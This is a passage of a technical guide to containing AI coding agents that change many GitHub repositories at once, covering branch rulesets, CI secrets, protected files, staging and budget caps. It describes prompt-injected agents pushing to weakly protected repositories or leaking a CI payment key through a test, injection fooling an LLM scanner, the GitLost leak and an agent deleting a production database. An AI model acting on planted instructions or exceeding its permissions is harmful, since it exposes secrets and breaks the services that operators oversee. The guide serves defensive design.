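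Rulesets have no automatic exemption for administrators. Each has a bypass list that can include roles, teams, apps and, since May 2026, individual accounts. GitHub (2026) added individual accounts partly so that service accounts no longer needed a team of their own. An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate action and appears prominently in the audit records. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced another kind, called exempt, which silently skips the rules for the listed role, team or app. GitHub suggests it for trusted, high-volume automation such as large migrations. An agent that renames a field in hundreds of repositories fits that description, but its mistakes would also spread furthest, and an exemption would make them harder to notice.

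Exemptions can remain in place after they are no longer needed. Copilot's agent originally could not sign its commits, so GitHub disabled it in repositories that required signatures. In November 2025, GitHub let administrators work around this by adding Copilot to the bypass list (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The agent has signed every commit since April 2026 (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so exemptions created for that reason are now unnecessary. Administrators who added one should check whether it is still there, especially if the same ruleset also requires reviews.

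### The least protected repository

Suppose billing requires two approvals and passing tests, while the client library has one maintainer and no branch rules. The rename run can write to both. An agent that follows planted instructions cannot change billing's `main`, but it can push directly to the library's. Billing will receive the bad code the next time it updates the library. Billing's two approvals cover only changes made in billing, and a reviewer who sees only a new version number is unlikely to read the library's code.

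The least protected repository in the run therefore determines how much damage the run can do, particularly when the others depend on it. Weak protection can be a deliberate choice. Mikhalev maintains more than a hundred public repositories alone, and agents write most of the commits in his name. He blocks force pushes and deletions but doesn't require reviews or checks, partly because a required review needs a second person.

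Organisations on GitHub's Team and Enterprise plans can set one ruleset for many repositories. A repository's own administrators can add stricter rules but cannot weaken the shared ones, because the strictest version applies. If the organisation requires one approval and the billing repository requires two, changes to billing need two. GitHub also prevents administrators from renaming a covered branch to a name the ruleset doesn't cover.

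An organisation-wide ruleset suits requirements that are the same everywhere, such as a pull request, one approval and no force pushes. Tests are harder to require this way because a required check has to match the name of a CI job in each repository. Mikhalev points out that renaming a job would block every merge in that repository until somebody edited the rule. His alternative is a merge workflow that starts only when the verification job has finished, so it needs no central list of names. For a company with different tests in each repository, it seems sensible to require reviews centrally and let each team choose its tests, though how well the library is tested would still depend on its maintainer.

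Bypass lists need the most care in a shared ruleset. An account that is exempt from it is exempt in every repository it covers.

### When a push starts CI

Even an unmerged feature branch can do harm. A push or a new pull request can start CI, which runs code from the branch, including any tests and build scripts the agent has just written. CI jobs may also hold secrets that the agent doesn't have.

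A company might keep the payment key out of the agent's environment but store it in billing's CI, where the tests need it. A hijacked agent could then write a test that sends the key to an outside server, and push the branch. Protecting `main` would not prevent this, because CI would run the test before a reviewer opened the pull request.

GitHub treats Copilot cloud agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. CI does not start on the agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub tells reviewers to check changes under `.github/workflows/` especially carefully, because that directory contains the CI configuration. That advice is sound but too narrow. In the payment-key example, the malicious code is in an ordinary test file, so the reviewer needs to read everything that CI will execute.

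Requiring approval slows the agent, because it cannot learn from CI whether its change works until a person has looked at it. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets repository administrators remove the wait, though approval remains the default. Skipping it is reasonable where the CI jobs hold no secrets and have read-only tokens, which may be true of reports but not of billing.

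Pull requests from GitHub's automation account, `github-actions[bot]`, used to be unable to start CI, so people sometimes risked merging untested code by accident. Since June 2026, a person with write access has been able to approve the CI run, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). Someone writing an agentic workflow can also supply an extra token, which is used to push an empty commit that starts CI automatically. This is convenient, but it deserves the same caution as Copilot's option to skip approval.

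An agent that pushes with a developer's own credentials probably gets no such pause, since GitHub treats the push as coming from a trusted colleague. GitHub also holds CI runs that look suspicious until someone approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. The article advises owners to check who started the run, which permissions it requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code, and not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue. Automatic detection can miss suspicious runs, so it is safer to keep powerful secrets out of branch CI.

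### Protected files

Within its own branch, an agent can normally edit any file. Some files have much more influence than others, because they control the tests, the reviewers or the behaviour of later agents. GitHub Agentic Workflows refuses changes to many of these by default, both when it opens a pull request and when it adds commits to an existing one. The protected files include:

- Dependency manifests and lockfiles, which record the outside packages a program uses, such as `package.json` for Node.js and `go.mod` for Go.
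- Instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`.
- CI and other repository settings under `.github/`, along with every other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot.
- `CODEOWNERS`, the file that assigns code owners, and common documents such as `README.md` and `CHANGELOG.md`, which agents often read as context.

The workflow's author chooses what happens when the agent changes a protected file. Under `blocked`, the default, the write fails with an error. Under `fallback-to-issue`, GitHub opens an issue with a warning and instructions, and a person decides whether to go ahead with the pull request. The `allowed` policy removes the restriction.

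These defaults block dependency upgrades, one of the most common reasons to change many repositories at once, because an upgrade has to edit the manifest. The rename would have the same problem, because checkout, billing and reports need the new version of the client library. If they are Node.js programs, that version number is in `package.json`. GitHub's own Dependabot example also needs an exception, because the file it adds belongs under `.github/`.

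Choosing `fallback-to-issue` for an upgrade across 100 repositories would leave people with 100 issues to work through. Choosing `allowed` would avoid that, but it would also open the CI settings and agent instructions to changes that an upgrade doesn't need. A narrower exception is better:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    protected-files:
      policy: fallback-to-issue
      exclude:
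        - package.json
        - package-lock.json
```

With this setting, the agent can change the two dependency files freely, but a change to any other protected file goes to a person. An author can also add `allowed-files`, which lists the only paths the agent may change. GitHub applies both checks, so a protected file listed in `allowed-files` still needs an exception.

File rules apply to a whole file, so they cannot allow one edit and block another within it. In a Node.js project, `package.json` holds version numbers and can also hold commands that run when someone installs or tests the program. An exception that lets the agent edit this file to raise the library's version also lets it change those commands. A person or a program still has to check that only the expected version changed.

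According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protection also covers only safe outputs, not direct write permissions or custom jobs. A workflow with either could change the protected files without going through these checks.

Push rulesets can enforce similar limits on the server by refusing any push that changes a listed path, on any branch and from any tool, including pushes to forks. People who maintain the CI settings would then need to be on the bypass list, but the agent's account should stay off it. GitHub offers push rulesets only for private and internal repositories. If the client library is public, the company can instead require code owners to review changes to those files before they are merged, but CI may run the agent's version before that review.

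## Staging changes before they reach the real repositories

Staging holds a change where it can do little harm until a person or a program has checked it. This can catch mistakes that branch rules and protected files miss, since those block only the writes that somebody thought to forbid. For example, if the rename run changes the payment company's number in billing by mistake, its pull request breaks none of those rules. In the simplest form of staging, the agent prepares the change and a separate job writes it. A company can also send the writes to a copy of the repository first.

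### From the agent's commits to a pull request

GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work this way for its safe outputs. The designers assumed that an agent would try to make changes it shouldn't, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*. A pull request in billing goes through these steps:

1. The agent works in a clone of billing with read-only access to GitHub. It edits the files, runs tests and commits the result locally.
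2. It requests a pull request by calling a tool with a title, a description and a branch name. The tool checks the format and adds the request to a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. When the agent finishes, its job exports the commits as a patch, a file that lists the lines each commit added and removed. It uploads the patch and the request to GitHub's storage.
4. A second job, which has no write permission, downloads these files and scans them for threats.
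5. If the scan passes, a third job with write permission checks the request against the workflow's limits, including its list of repositories. It then applies the patch to a new branch.
6. The third job pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

A hijacked agent therefore has no write token to steal, but it still controls what goes into the patch.

The tool in step 2 reports success as soon as it has recorded the request, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). The agent's closing message could therefore list four pull requests even if the writing job later refuses one. A developer should check GitHub itself before telling the other teams that the rename is ready for review.

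If the writing job cannot push code for one pull request, it cancels the run's remaining outputs that don't push code, such as comments and labels, but not the other pull requests. The rename could therefore end up with only three of its four pull requests.

Keeping several clones on one machine creates another risk, because the system must work out which folder belongs to which repository. An attacker who controls the agent could create a folder whose Git settings name the wrong repository. The specification's main defence is to consult the clones declared in the workflow's `checkout` setting before searching the machine for others. The rename workflow should declare all four repositories there rather than leave the agent to clone them.

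### When the target branch has moved

A colleague may merge another change into the billing repository while the agent works, so the writing job fetches the latest target branch before it applies the patch. It applies the patch with a three-way merge, which compares the agent's and the colleague's versions with the one they both started from.

If the two sets of edits don't conflict, the job opens the pull request against the current branch. If they do, the job applies the patch to the commit where the agent started and opens the pull request from there. GitHub then shows the conflicts on the pull request for a person to resolve. GitHub describes this procedure for patches, but a workflow can also send its commits as a bundle, a file that contains the Git commits.

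A clean merge shows only that the edits don't conflict as text. Suppose the agent renames `customer_id` while a colleague adds a function to billing that reads it. The patch applies cleanly, but the new function still uses the old name, and the agent's tests ran before that function existed. Only tests on the merged result could catch this, which is a good reason to keep runs short in busy repositories.

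### The scan before writing

By default, another language model runs the scan in step 4, using the same engine as the agent but with security instructions. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it checks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow fails before the writing job starts. The workflow also stops if the scan crashes, which is the right default.

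If the warning is less serious, the pull request still opens, but with a review that requests changes and explains why. The review would do less to prevent a merge in the client library, where no rule requires a review first.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the scanner can read the patch, the agent's requests and the workflow's instructions, but not the live repository. It could detect a payment key pasted into the code, but it would probably miss the mistaken rename in billing, which contains no secret and looks like the change the developer asked for. An attacker may also have influenced the material the scanner reads, so an injection that worked on the agent might work on the scanner too.

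Teams can add conventional tools that don't follow instructions in the text they scan, such as TruffleHog, which searches for secrets, and Semgrep, which searches for dangerous code patterns. They should test whatever they add. One of GitHub's examples uses Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe", and accepts the change if the model's answer contains "safe". Because "unsafe" contains "safe", the example would also accept every change the model rejects. Planting a fake secret in a trial patch would reveal this kind of fault in a few minutes.

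In July 2026, Noma Security researchers disclosed that a crafted issue in a public repository could cause agentic workflows to expose data from private repositories, as in the Pacman leak (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026).

### Preview mode

A team can preview changes before any pull request exists by setting `staged: true` in the workflow. The agent works as usual, but the writing job only describes what it would have done. For a new pull request, the description includes the title, body, branch and full diff, according to GitHub's *Staged Mode*. For commits added to an existing pull request, it includes only the branch and a summary of the patch. A team can also preview pull requests while letting comments go through normally.

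Preview mode takes almost no work to maintain, and it is a good test of the agent's judgement. A billing engineer who read the diff could notice that the agent had renamed the payment company's number.

A preview doesn't test whether the agent has permission to write to the real repository. GitHub's *SideRepoOps*, a guide to running workflows from a separate repository, accidentally gives an example. It tells the reader to create a token that can read code and write pull requests, then shows a workflow that uses the token to open a pull request. But GitHub's specification says that opening one also requires write access to code, because the job has to create a branch. A preview of this workflow could show a correct diff, and the first real attempt would presumably still fail.

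Sequences of writes are also hard to preview when one write depends on another. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a previewed write doesn't count as a success, so any write that depends on it doesn't run. CI doesn't run on the change either, because a preview creates no branch or pull request.

Custom output jobs receive a signal that preview mode is on, but their authors have to write the code that checks for it. Without that check, a job that posts to Slack will still post during a preview. The preview appears in the run summary of the repository where the workflow runs. If the rename runs from a public library repository, the company should check who could read the billing repository's diff there.

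### Shadow evaluation

Shadow evaluation makes real writes to a repository that isn't in production. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends it when the writes themselves need testing, for example when a workflow crosses repositories or several runs may overlap. A team could start two runs of the rename at the same time and check for duplicate pull requests, which a preview could not show.

GitHub advises keeping the shadow repository small and disposable so it doesn't become a second system to maintain. A team that wants to measure accuracy should save each change when the workflow proposes it and record who later corrects it. A billing engineer's correction is good evidence of a mistake, but an automatic formatter's edit probably isn't.

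The easiest way to try staging is GitHub's `gh aw trial` command. It creates a temporary private repository, runs the workflow there and saves the results, according to GitHub's *TrialOps*. One option copies in the contents of a real repository so the agent works on actual code, and another deletes the temporary repository afterwards. The `--repo` option, however, creates real issues and pull requests in the repository the user specifies.

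The command can also repeat a trial, which is useful because an agent may act differently each time. A few clean trials are weak evidence, though. If the agent misread billing in one run out of five, three independent trials would all be clean about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

A push to a temporary repository cannot show whether the billing repository's branch rules would allow the same push, or whether the production token covers that repository. GitHub's examples also copy only one repository at a time, so the company would have to create the other copies itself to test the four changes together.

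### Forks and mirrors

A fork is a copy of a repository that stays linked to the original on the hosting service, so people can propose changes from one to the other. GitHub Agentic Workflows can push the agent's branch to a fork and open the pull request in the original. The team can supply separate credentials for the two steps, one that allows pushing code only to the fork and another that allows managing pull requests in the original but not changing its code. Someone who stole both credentials still couldn't push code to the original.

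The specification allows this only with a fork that the company has set aside for its automation, not an outside contributor's fork. It recommends creating a new branch from the original repository's current code for each change, so nobody has to keep the rest of the fork up to date. The company still has to manage an extra repository and credential for each original it protects this way.

A fork limits where the agent's code goes, but reviewers still receive a real pull request. Some automation may treat that pull request differently because it comes from a fork. According to GitHub's *Fork Support*, agentic workflows that start on pull requests ignore those from forks by default, so a team that uses one for reviews has to list the fork as trusted. If the billing repository's CI withholds the payment key from forks, a hijacked agent can't write a test that steals the key, but the payment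 tests can't run on the fork's pull requests either.

A mirror is a separate copy that the company refreshes from the original. People can merge the change there, run the service and throw everything away, so it is the most realistic rehearsal. It also takes the most work to maintain. Git copies the code and its history, but the hosting service stores branch rules, secrets and permissions separately, so somebody has to recreate them and keep them current.

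Mirrors need test credentials, not copies of the real ones. A mirror copies the repository's CI configuration along with its code, and that configuration may include a job that deploys the service after a merge. If the mirror also had production keys, merging a trial change there could deploy it to production. A mirror of private code also needs the same read restrictions as the original.

| Form of staging | What it tests | What it leaves untested | Upkeep |
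|---|---|---|---|
| Preview mode | The agent's proposed changes | Tokens, pushes, CI and merges | Almost none |
| Shadow evaluation in a temporary repository | The writing job, including repeated and overlapping runs | The originals' own rules and permissions | Low if the team deletes it afterwards |
| Fork | Review of a real pull request without giving the agent's code a branch in the original | The effects of merging | One more repository and credential for each original |
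| Mirror | Merging the change and running the result | Outside users, production data and recent changes to the original | High, because the settings need updating as well as the code |

### GitHub's ladder to production writes

GitHub recommends running a workflow first in report-only mode, then in preview mode, then against a shadow repository if its writes need testing, and finally against the real repositories. If the main worry is poor decisions, the team can skip the shadow repository. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends the same steps for workflows that cover many repositories.

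GitHub gives this advice without measurements of how many mistakes each step catches. When the public preview began, Carvana, a used-car retailer, said the system's flexibility and built-in controls gave it confidence to run agents across complex systems, including for changes that span several repositories (GitHub). A customer's endorsement in a product announcement is weak evidence for any particular step, and this one didn't describe how Carvana stages its changes.

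The ladder also has a gap for one-off changes, because it promotes the workflow to production rather than the patch that people checked. After a successful preview, the team turns preview mode off and runs the agent again, which may produce different code. Reviewers who approved the first diff then have to read the new one just as carefully.

For the rename, it would be better to save the four patches from the staging run and apply them to the original repositories. A three-way merge could handle small changes made to the originals in the meantime, and the four patches would still match each other. This wouldn't work for a weekly workflow such as GitHub's Dependabot rollout, because each run has different changes to make. The team can test only the workflow in staging and has to review each week's output separately.

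### Staging copies of the four repositories

Four mirrors are a lot of work for a field rename, and the owning teams would probably catch the billing mistake with less effort by each reading a preview. For a migration across hundreds of repositories, mirroring a few representative ones could be worthwhile. The rename is a small example of what mirrors can reveal.

The most useful test is to merge all four changes in the copies and run the services together. If the agent missed a use of `customer_id` in the reports service, that service should fail because the edited library no longer has that name. The copies must therefore use the edited library, which the company could publish to a test package registry. CI on the workflow's pull requests needs a person's approval or an extra token before it starts, as it does in the original repositories.

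Billing's test data determines whether the copies reveal the payment mistake. If the tests use a saved response from the payment company, that response still contains `customer_id`, so the wrongly renamed code cannot find the field and the test fails. If the tests build an imitation response in code, the agent may have renamed the field there too, in which case the tests pass.

Other problems lie outside the copies. If the library is open source, other people's programs outside the four repositories may read `customer_id`. The company's production database may hold millions of records saved under the old name, and messages written before the change may still be in a queue. A staging database filled with new records would contain neither. Copying production data into it would expose more of these cases but also give the agent's code access to customers' private information.

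The copies also start to go out of date as soon as the company makes them. If a colleague adds a report on Tuesday that uses `customer_id`, the tests will still pass on a mirror made on Monday, because it doesn't contain the report. Branch rules can change too, for example if billing starts to require signed commits. The company should refresh the copies just before the rehearsal, and search the originals for `customer_id` once more before it merges anything.

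## Capping steps, time, cost and output

Staging lets people check a change before it reaches the real repositories, but it doesn't limit how long the agent works or how much it proposes. The rename run might retry billing's failing tests all night, or request 40 pull requests when four would be enough. Teams use two kinds of cap to limit this. An effort cap limits the model turns, tool calls, minutes or money a run may use. An output cap limits how many pull requests it may create, how many files it may change, how many kilobytes its patches may contain, or how many other workflows it may start.

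A team needs to cap both effort (steps, time and cost) and output. An agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test spends money without producing anything, so only an effort cap stops it. An agent that runs a code formatter over a whole repository can change 3,000 files with one command that takes little time or money, and only an output cap would catch that.

### What counts as a step

Products measure step budgets in different units, so a limit of 40 turns copied from one product to another can allow a very different amount of work. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, `max-turns` counts calls to the language model. In mini-SWE-agent, a small research agent that works entirely through shell commands, the natural unit is the command. *EET* (2026), a study of stopping agents early, defines a turn as a single tool call when describing an earlier method by Gao and Peng. *The Scaffold Effect in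 Coding Agents* (2026) warns that each harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, has its own definition of a turn, and that one turn may contain several model calls.

Money is easier to compare. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) makes one credit worth one US cent and calculates the cost of each model call like this:

credits = 100 × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + the same for cached and reasoning tokens)

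Tokens here are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and prices are in dollars per token. In GitHub's worked example, a call with 1,000 input tokens, 400 of them from a cache, and 200 output tokens costs about half a credit. A coding agent's calls usually cost much more because each one includes the conversation up to that point and the code the agent has read.

### Default caps in GitHub Agentic Workflows

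| Cap | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per workflow run | `max-turns` | 500 |
| Credits per workflow run | `max-ai-credits` | 1,000 ($10) |
| Credits per workflow in any 24 hours | `max-daily-ai-credits` | 5,000 ($50) |
| Agent's working time | `timeout-minutes` | 20 minutes |
| Pull requests per workflow run | `max` under `create-pull-request` | 1 |
| Files changed per pull request | `max-patch-files` | 100 |
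| Patch size per pull request | `max-patch-size` | 1,024 KB |
| Other workflows started per workflow run | `max` under `dispatch-workflow` | 1 |

The caps on model calls and credits apply to every model and agent program the system supports, according to GitHub's *AI Engines*. Package documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that a proxy in the system's firewall enforces both caps. Counting at the proxy is better than counting inside the agent, where a command that started a second copy of the agent could begin a fresh count. The proxy receives the calls from both copies, as long as it is their only route to the model.

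Which cap a run reaches first depends on the model. According to GitHub's guide to Copilot's command-line tool, most model calls cost more than 20 credits, so 1,000 credits would pay for fewer than 50 calls and the run would never reach the cap of 500. Cheaper models can reverse this order. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on five bug fixes, with median costs that work out at roughly one to three cents per turn. At those prices, 1,000 credits would cover between about 330 and 1,080 turns. In the same experiment, raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost of a task by between 3.6 and 6.5, so a credit cap that suits one effort setting can be far too low for another.

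The 20-minute limit is probably the first problem for the rename. If each of the four repositories takes four minutes to test, one round of tests uses 16 minutes and leaves the agent almost no time to fix failures. The team should raise the limit, but also set a timeout on individual commands so that one hung test can't use up all the time. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, jobs other than the agent's get GitHub's ordinary limit of 360 minutes unless their author sets a shorter one.

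The daily credit cap mostly restrains scheduled and automatic runs. GitHub skips it when a person starts the workflow by hand or through a command in a comment, because the cap would otherwise block work that someone deliberately asked for. GitHub also skips it when another workflow calls this one, because the calling workflow is supposed to enforce its own budget.

A separate setting, `user-rate-limit`, restricts how often one person can start a workflow, for example to five times an hour. By default it exempts everyone with write access. It therefore protects a public repository from outsiders who repeatedly open issues to trigger the agent, but does not limit a colleague's faulty script unless the workflow author removes the exemption.

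### Whether sub-agents and retries share a cap

If each sub-agent gets its own allowance, the real limit is the cap multiplied by the number of sub-agents. Copilot's command-line tool avoids this by letting a developer set one credit limit for the whole session. Model calls, sub-agents and background work such as summarising old messages all count towards that limit, according to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026).

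In GitHub Agentic Workflows, how the limits apply depends on how the orchestrator starts its workers. Workers started with `dispatch-workflow` are independent workflow runs, as GitHub's *OrchestratorOps* explains, so each one gets its own limits of 1,000 credits and 20 minutes. A worker started with `call-workflow` belongs to the orchestrator's workflow run but has its own settings, so a team should check its logs before assuming that the two share one credit limit.

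GitHub's *Cost Management* describes a log that groups an orchestrator and all its workers into one "episode" and totals their usage. That total is the right figure for judging what a rollout cost, but it is only available afterwards, so it can't limit the run.

Retries can multiply a cap in the same way. GitHub's built-in wrappers for Copilot, Claude Code and Codex retry a failed attempt up to three times, waiting five seconds before the first retry and at most a minute before later ones. All four attempts presumably share the credit limit, since the proxy applies it to the whole workflow run. The security scan gets no retries by default, because repeating a failed scan would spend money without anyone noticing. Cursor allows 10 attempts to fix CI per pull request, so adding repositories to the run adds attempts.

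Agents that start other agents need the strictest limit. If a workflow starts three agents and each agent starts three more, the third generation has 27 agents and the fifth has 243. GitHub's default limit of one started workflow keeps each generation to one new agent, but a workflow author can raise the limit to 50. One summary table in GitHub's documentation gives the default as three, so it is safer to set the number in the workflow.

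GitHub also enforces a five-second delay between one started workflow and the next. This spreads the load on its servers but gives people little time to react, since fifty workflows would all start within about four minutes.

### How turn caps affect success

A tight cap saves money on runs that are stuck, but it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports an experiment that ran mini-SWE-agent on five tasks with eleven versions of the instructions. At first, 112 runs hit the limit of 60 turns. When the researchers reran those with a limit of 120, 108 completed successfully.

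Most of the runs that hit the cap could therefore still have succeeded. But the second attempts started from scratch, so some may have finished in fewer than 60 turns by luck. The tasks were also easy for this model, which solved four of the five at least 98 percent of the time. On harder tasks, a larger share of long runs might be stuck.

Runs with vague instructions also reached the 60-turn cap more often, because the agent needed more turns to work out what to do. It would probably need more turns if a developer wrote "rename `customer_id`" without naming the four repositories or mentioning the payment company's field. Writing a more specific prompt may cost less than raising the cap.

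Spotify found that a small turn budget suited only small changes. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes an agent that Spotify engineers built to make the same change across many repositories. The user supplied a prompt and a list of files, and the agent edited the files over several turns, getting feedback from the build system each turn. A session ended after 10 turns, and a task could have three session retries. If the first session didn't count as a retry, a task could use up to 40 turns.

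This worked for edits such as changing a configuration flag, but it often ran out of turns on cascading changes, such as updating a public method and then every place that called it. The customer field rename is also a cascading change, and it spans four repositories instead of a few files. More turns might not have been enough for Spotify's agent, which also tended to forget the original task after a few turns as its context filled up. Spotify moved to Claude Code. By the time it published *1,500+ PRs Later*, it had used Claude Code for about 50 migrations and merged more than 1,500 pull requests from its agents. The article reports both figures and lists the cost of running models at scale as a continuing concern.

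Gao and Peng proposed setting the cap from past runs. According to *EET*, their agent starts with a turn limit at the 25th percentile of a set of earlier runs. If it reaches that limit before finishing, it gets one extension, to the 50th percentile. This cuts costs, but if agents worked as before, half of the runs would still hit the extended limit. That may be acceptable for separate bug fixes, where a failed run loses only one fix, but a failed rename across repositories can leave them incompatible with each other.

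*EET* tests a different approach, which uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the total cost of an agent called Agentless from $13.77 to $6.18, while the share of tasks solved rose from 33.2 to 41.0 percent. The improvement can't all be credited to stopping early, because the agent also received lessons from earlier runs.

No single turn limit suits every agent. In *EET*'s comparison, total model calls ranged from 4,500 to 151,038 depending on the agent and model. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has no built-in cap on steps or cost, so *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) could limit it only by time, to 40 minutes per task turn. The same study limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes.

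Adding a second cap may have no effect. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit their codebases between the rounds of a tournament, allowed 30 turns and $1 per round. The models almost never reached the cost limit, but some often used all their turns. A team that sets several caps should check which one stops its runs, since raising the others will change nothing.

These experiments gave agents one codebase at a time. They are good evidence that caps set by guesswork can cut off useful work, but they don't show how many turns a four-repository change needs. A few runs in preview mode would give a better estimate.

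### Output caps for the rename

The default of one pull request per workflow run is too low for the rename, which needs four. Raising it to four also raises the total the run may change, to 400 files and 4 MB of patches. That is far more than renaming a field should require, so the author can tighten the other caps at the same time:

```yaml
timeout-minutes: 60
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
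    max: 4
    max-patch-files: 20
    max-patch-size: 100
```

The numbers 20 and 100 are examples. Actual caps should be based on a search for `customer_id` in each repository, with some room for tests and documentation. A cap this close to the expected size also helps detect mistakes. If the agent's patch for reports touches 60 files, the agent has probably reformatted code or misread the task, and a person should review the patch before a pull request is opened.

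The writing job enforces these caps in different ways. If the agent requests more pull requests than `max` allows, GitHub's specification requires the job to reject the whole batch. With `max` set to three, a rename that requests four pull requests would open none. If one patch has too many files, only that pull request fails, and the others can still open. Rejecting the whole batch is safer when the changes depend on each other.

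When a patch exceeds the file limit, the error message shows the exact count and the setting to raise. This is convenient for a workflow that regenerates hundreds of files, but it makes raising the limit the easiest response to any failure. If the repository can rebuild the generated files, the workflow's author can leave them out of the patch with `excluded-files`. Excluded files skip the protected-file checks, which is harmless because they never enter the commit.

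### Five repositories a week

GitHub's *Example* of a Dependabot rollout shows how the caps combine. With five workers a week, one pull request each and 100 repositories to change, the full default allowances would add up to:

| | One week | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 5 | 100 |
| Pull requests | 5 | 100 |
| Changed files | 500 | 10,000 |
| Patches | 5 MB | 100 MB |
| Credits, counting the orchestrator | 6,000 ($60) | 120,000 ($1,200) |
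| Duration | 1 week | 20 weeks |

The credit figures exclude the machine time that GitHub bills separately. The file and patch totals are much higher than this job needs, because each pull request should add one short configuration file. Setting `max-patch-files: 1` would cut the weekly maximum from 500 files to five without slowing the rollout.

The rollout will take at least twenty weeks on the weekly schedule, and could easily take longer, because a repository gets its configuration only when somebody merges the pull request. If the first five pull requests are still open the next Monday, the orchestrator may choose the same repositories again because they still lack the configuration. It would then spend a second week on them and produce duplicate pull requests. Its instructions should also include a check for open pull requests.

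The orchestrator's prompt should also state the cap on workers. GitHub's prompt tells the orchestrator to start a worker for "every prioritized repository", which could be all 100 in the first week, but the settings allow only five. Under the specification, a batch that exceeds the cap is rejected in full, so an orchestrator that followed this prompt literally would start no workers. Adding "choose at most five" to the prompt avoids the conflict, and the cap still applies if the agent ignores that instruction.

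The cap of five applies to each orchestrator run, so extra runs raise the weekly total. GitHub also shows how to start the orchestrator from other events, including every push to the central repository's main branch. Ten pushes in a week could then start 50 workers. The daily credit cap may not help, because under GitHub's specification it doesn't apply to workflows called by another workflow. The small file that passes on these events has no budget either. A team that wants a weekly limit has to keep the orchestrator on a schedule or count the open pull requests before starting more workers.

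Raising the cap to its maximum of 50 would finish the rollout in two weeks, but 50 teams could receive a faulty pull request before anyone had reviewed the first. GitHub recommends staying at five until people have checked the workers' output. An author can also set `stop-after`, which prevents the agent from starting after a chosen date, in case nobody turns the schedule off.

### What a cap can't prevent

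Caps limit how much an agent does, but an agent can often cause harm with only a few actions. An agent with an administrator's token can delete a repository with one command, which is within any step budget. The agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds would have finished long before any of the time limits described here.

Small patches can also do great damage. Removing the old `customer_id` field from the client library may take one changed line, well under a kilobyte, and could break all three services. A malicious line added to the library would fit under the same cap. According to GitHub's specification, an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

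Wang makes a similar argument about money in *Cap What Copilot Spends, Not What It Ships*. An agent that stops at 500 credits might have written perfect code, or it might have introduced a security hole and deleted a database migration. Wang's company sells automated code review, so the conclusion suits its business, but the reasoning is sound. Credit limits keep a run from wasting money, but only permissions, tests and review can keep it from making a harmful change within the first ten cents of spending.

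### Running out halfway

A cap can also cause damage by stopping a run at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent has to change four repositories and runs out of credits after opening pull requests in two of them, the library and checkout. Nothing is broken yet, but a reviewer who sees a tidy pull request in the library has no way to tell that the billing changes are missing.

The simplest precaution is for the agent to edit and test all four clones before it pushes any branches or opens any pull requests. If it runs out of money during the edits, the repositories on GitHub are unchanged.

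This order also avoids a problem in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Once the agent has requested its first pull request, a watchdog ends its process if it prints nothing for 120 seconds, on the assumption that the work is done. If the agent requested the library's pull request and then started a long, silent test in checkout, the watchdog could end the process before the test finished, and the system may record the workflow run as a success. Users can raise `watchdog-timeout`, but it is better to finish all long tests before the first request.

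Some caps are soft, meaning the agent may exceed them. Copilot's session limit is soft because GitHub learns what a response cost only after it ends. Copilot therefore finishes the current response before it stops. The excess matters more when the limit is small. With a limit of 30 credits, a session that has used 29 could begin a 25-credit response and end at 54. GitHub recommends setting the limit above 30.

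When Copilot reaches its limit in an interactive session, it asks the user whether to raise the limit and can continue from where it stopped. An unattended run ends at that point. The soft limit lets Copilot finish its current response, but finishing the rename could take dozens more responses.

An unattended run therefore needs a reserve. For example, a team with a budget of 1,000 credits could have the agent stop making new edits at 800 and use the rest to run the tests, commit its work and write down what remains. Gao and Peng's single extension could serve the same purpose if the agent could use it only for finishing. Better still, a fixed script could list the branches and pull requests the run has created, since it needs no model credits and works even if the agent has lost track of the task. Undoing a half-finished change is a separate job for after the run has stopped.

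An agent can plan how to finish only if it knows how much of its budget is left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* describes adding a count of commands used to every result that mini-SWE-agent received. Without the count, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The researchers noticed this while setting up the experiment and published no comparison, but it is easy to believe, because an agent that doesn't know its limit has no reason to stop reading and start editing.

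Showing an agent a running count isn't always enough to keep it within its limit. *CodeClash* also told its models how many turns and how much money they had used, and some still regularly ran out of turns. A visible limit might also make an agent hurry, for example by skipping billing's tests because only three turns remain. Required checks on the server would catch that. For the rename, an instruction when the reserve begins would probably help more than a running count. It could tell the agent to stop editing, open no pull request for unfinished work, and report which of the four repositories are ready.

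## Testing and reviewing changes across repositories

A run can stay within all its caps and still produce wrong code. Tests should catch most of these mistakes and reviewers some of the rest, but both usually check one repository at a time.

Spotify has described its checks on agent-written changes in unusual detail. It had used scripts to change code in bulk for years before it used agents, so its experience also allows a comparison of the two methods.

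### Spotify's system for bulk changes

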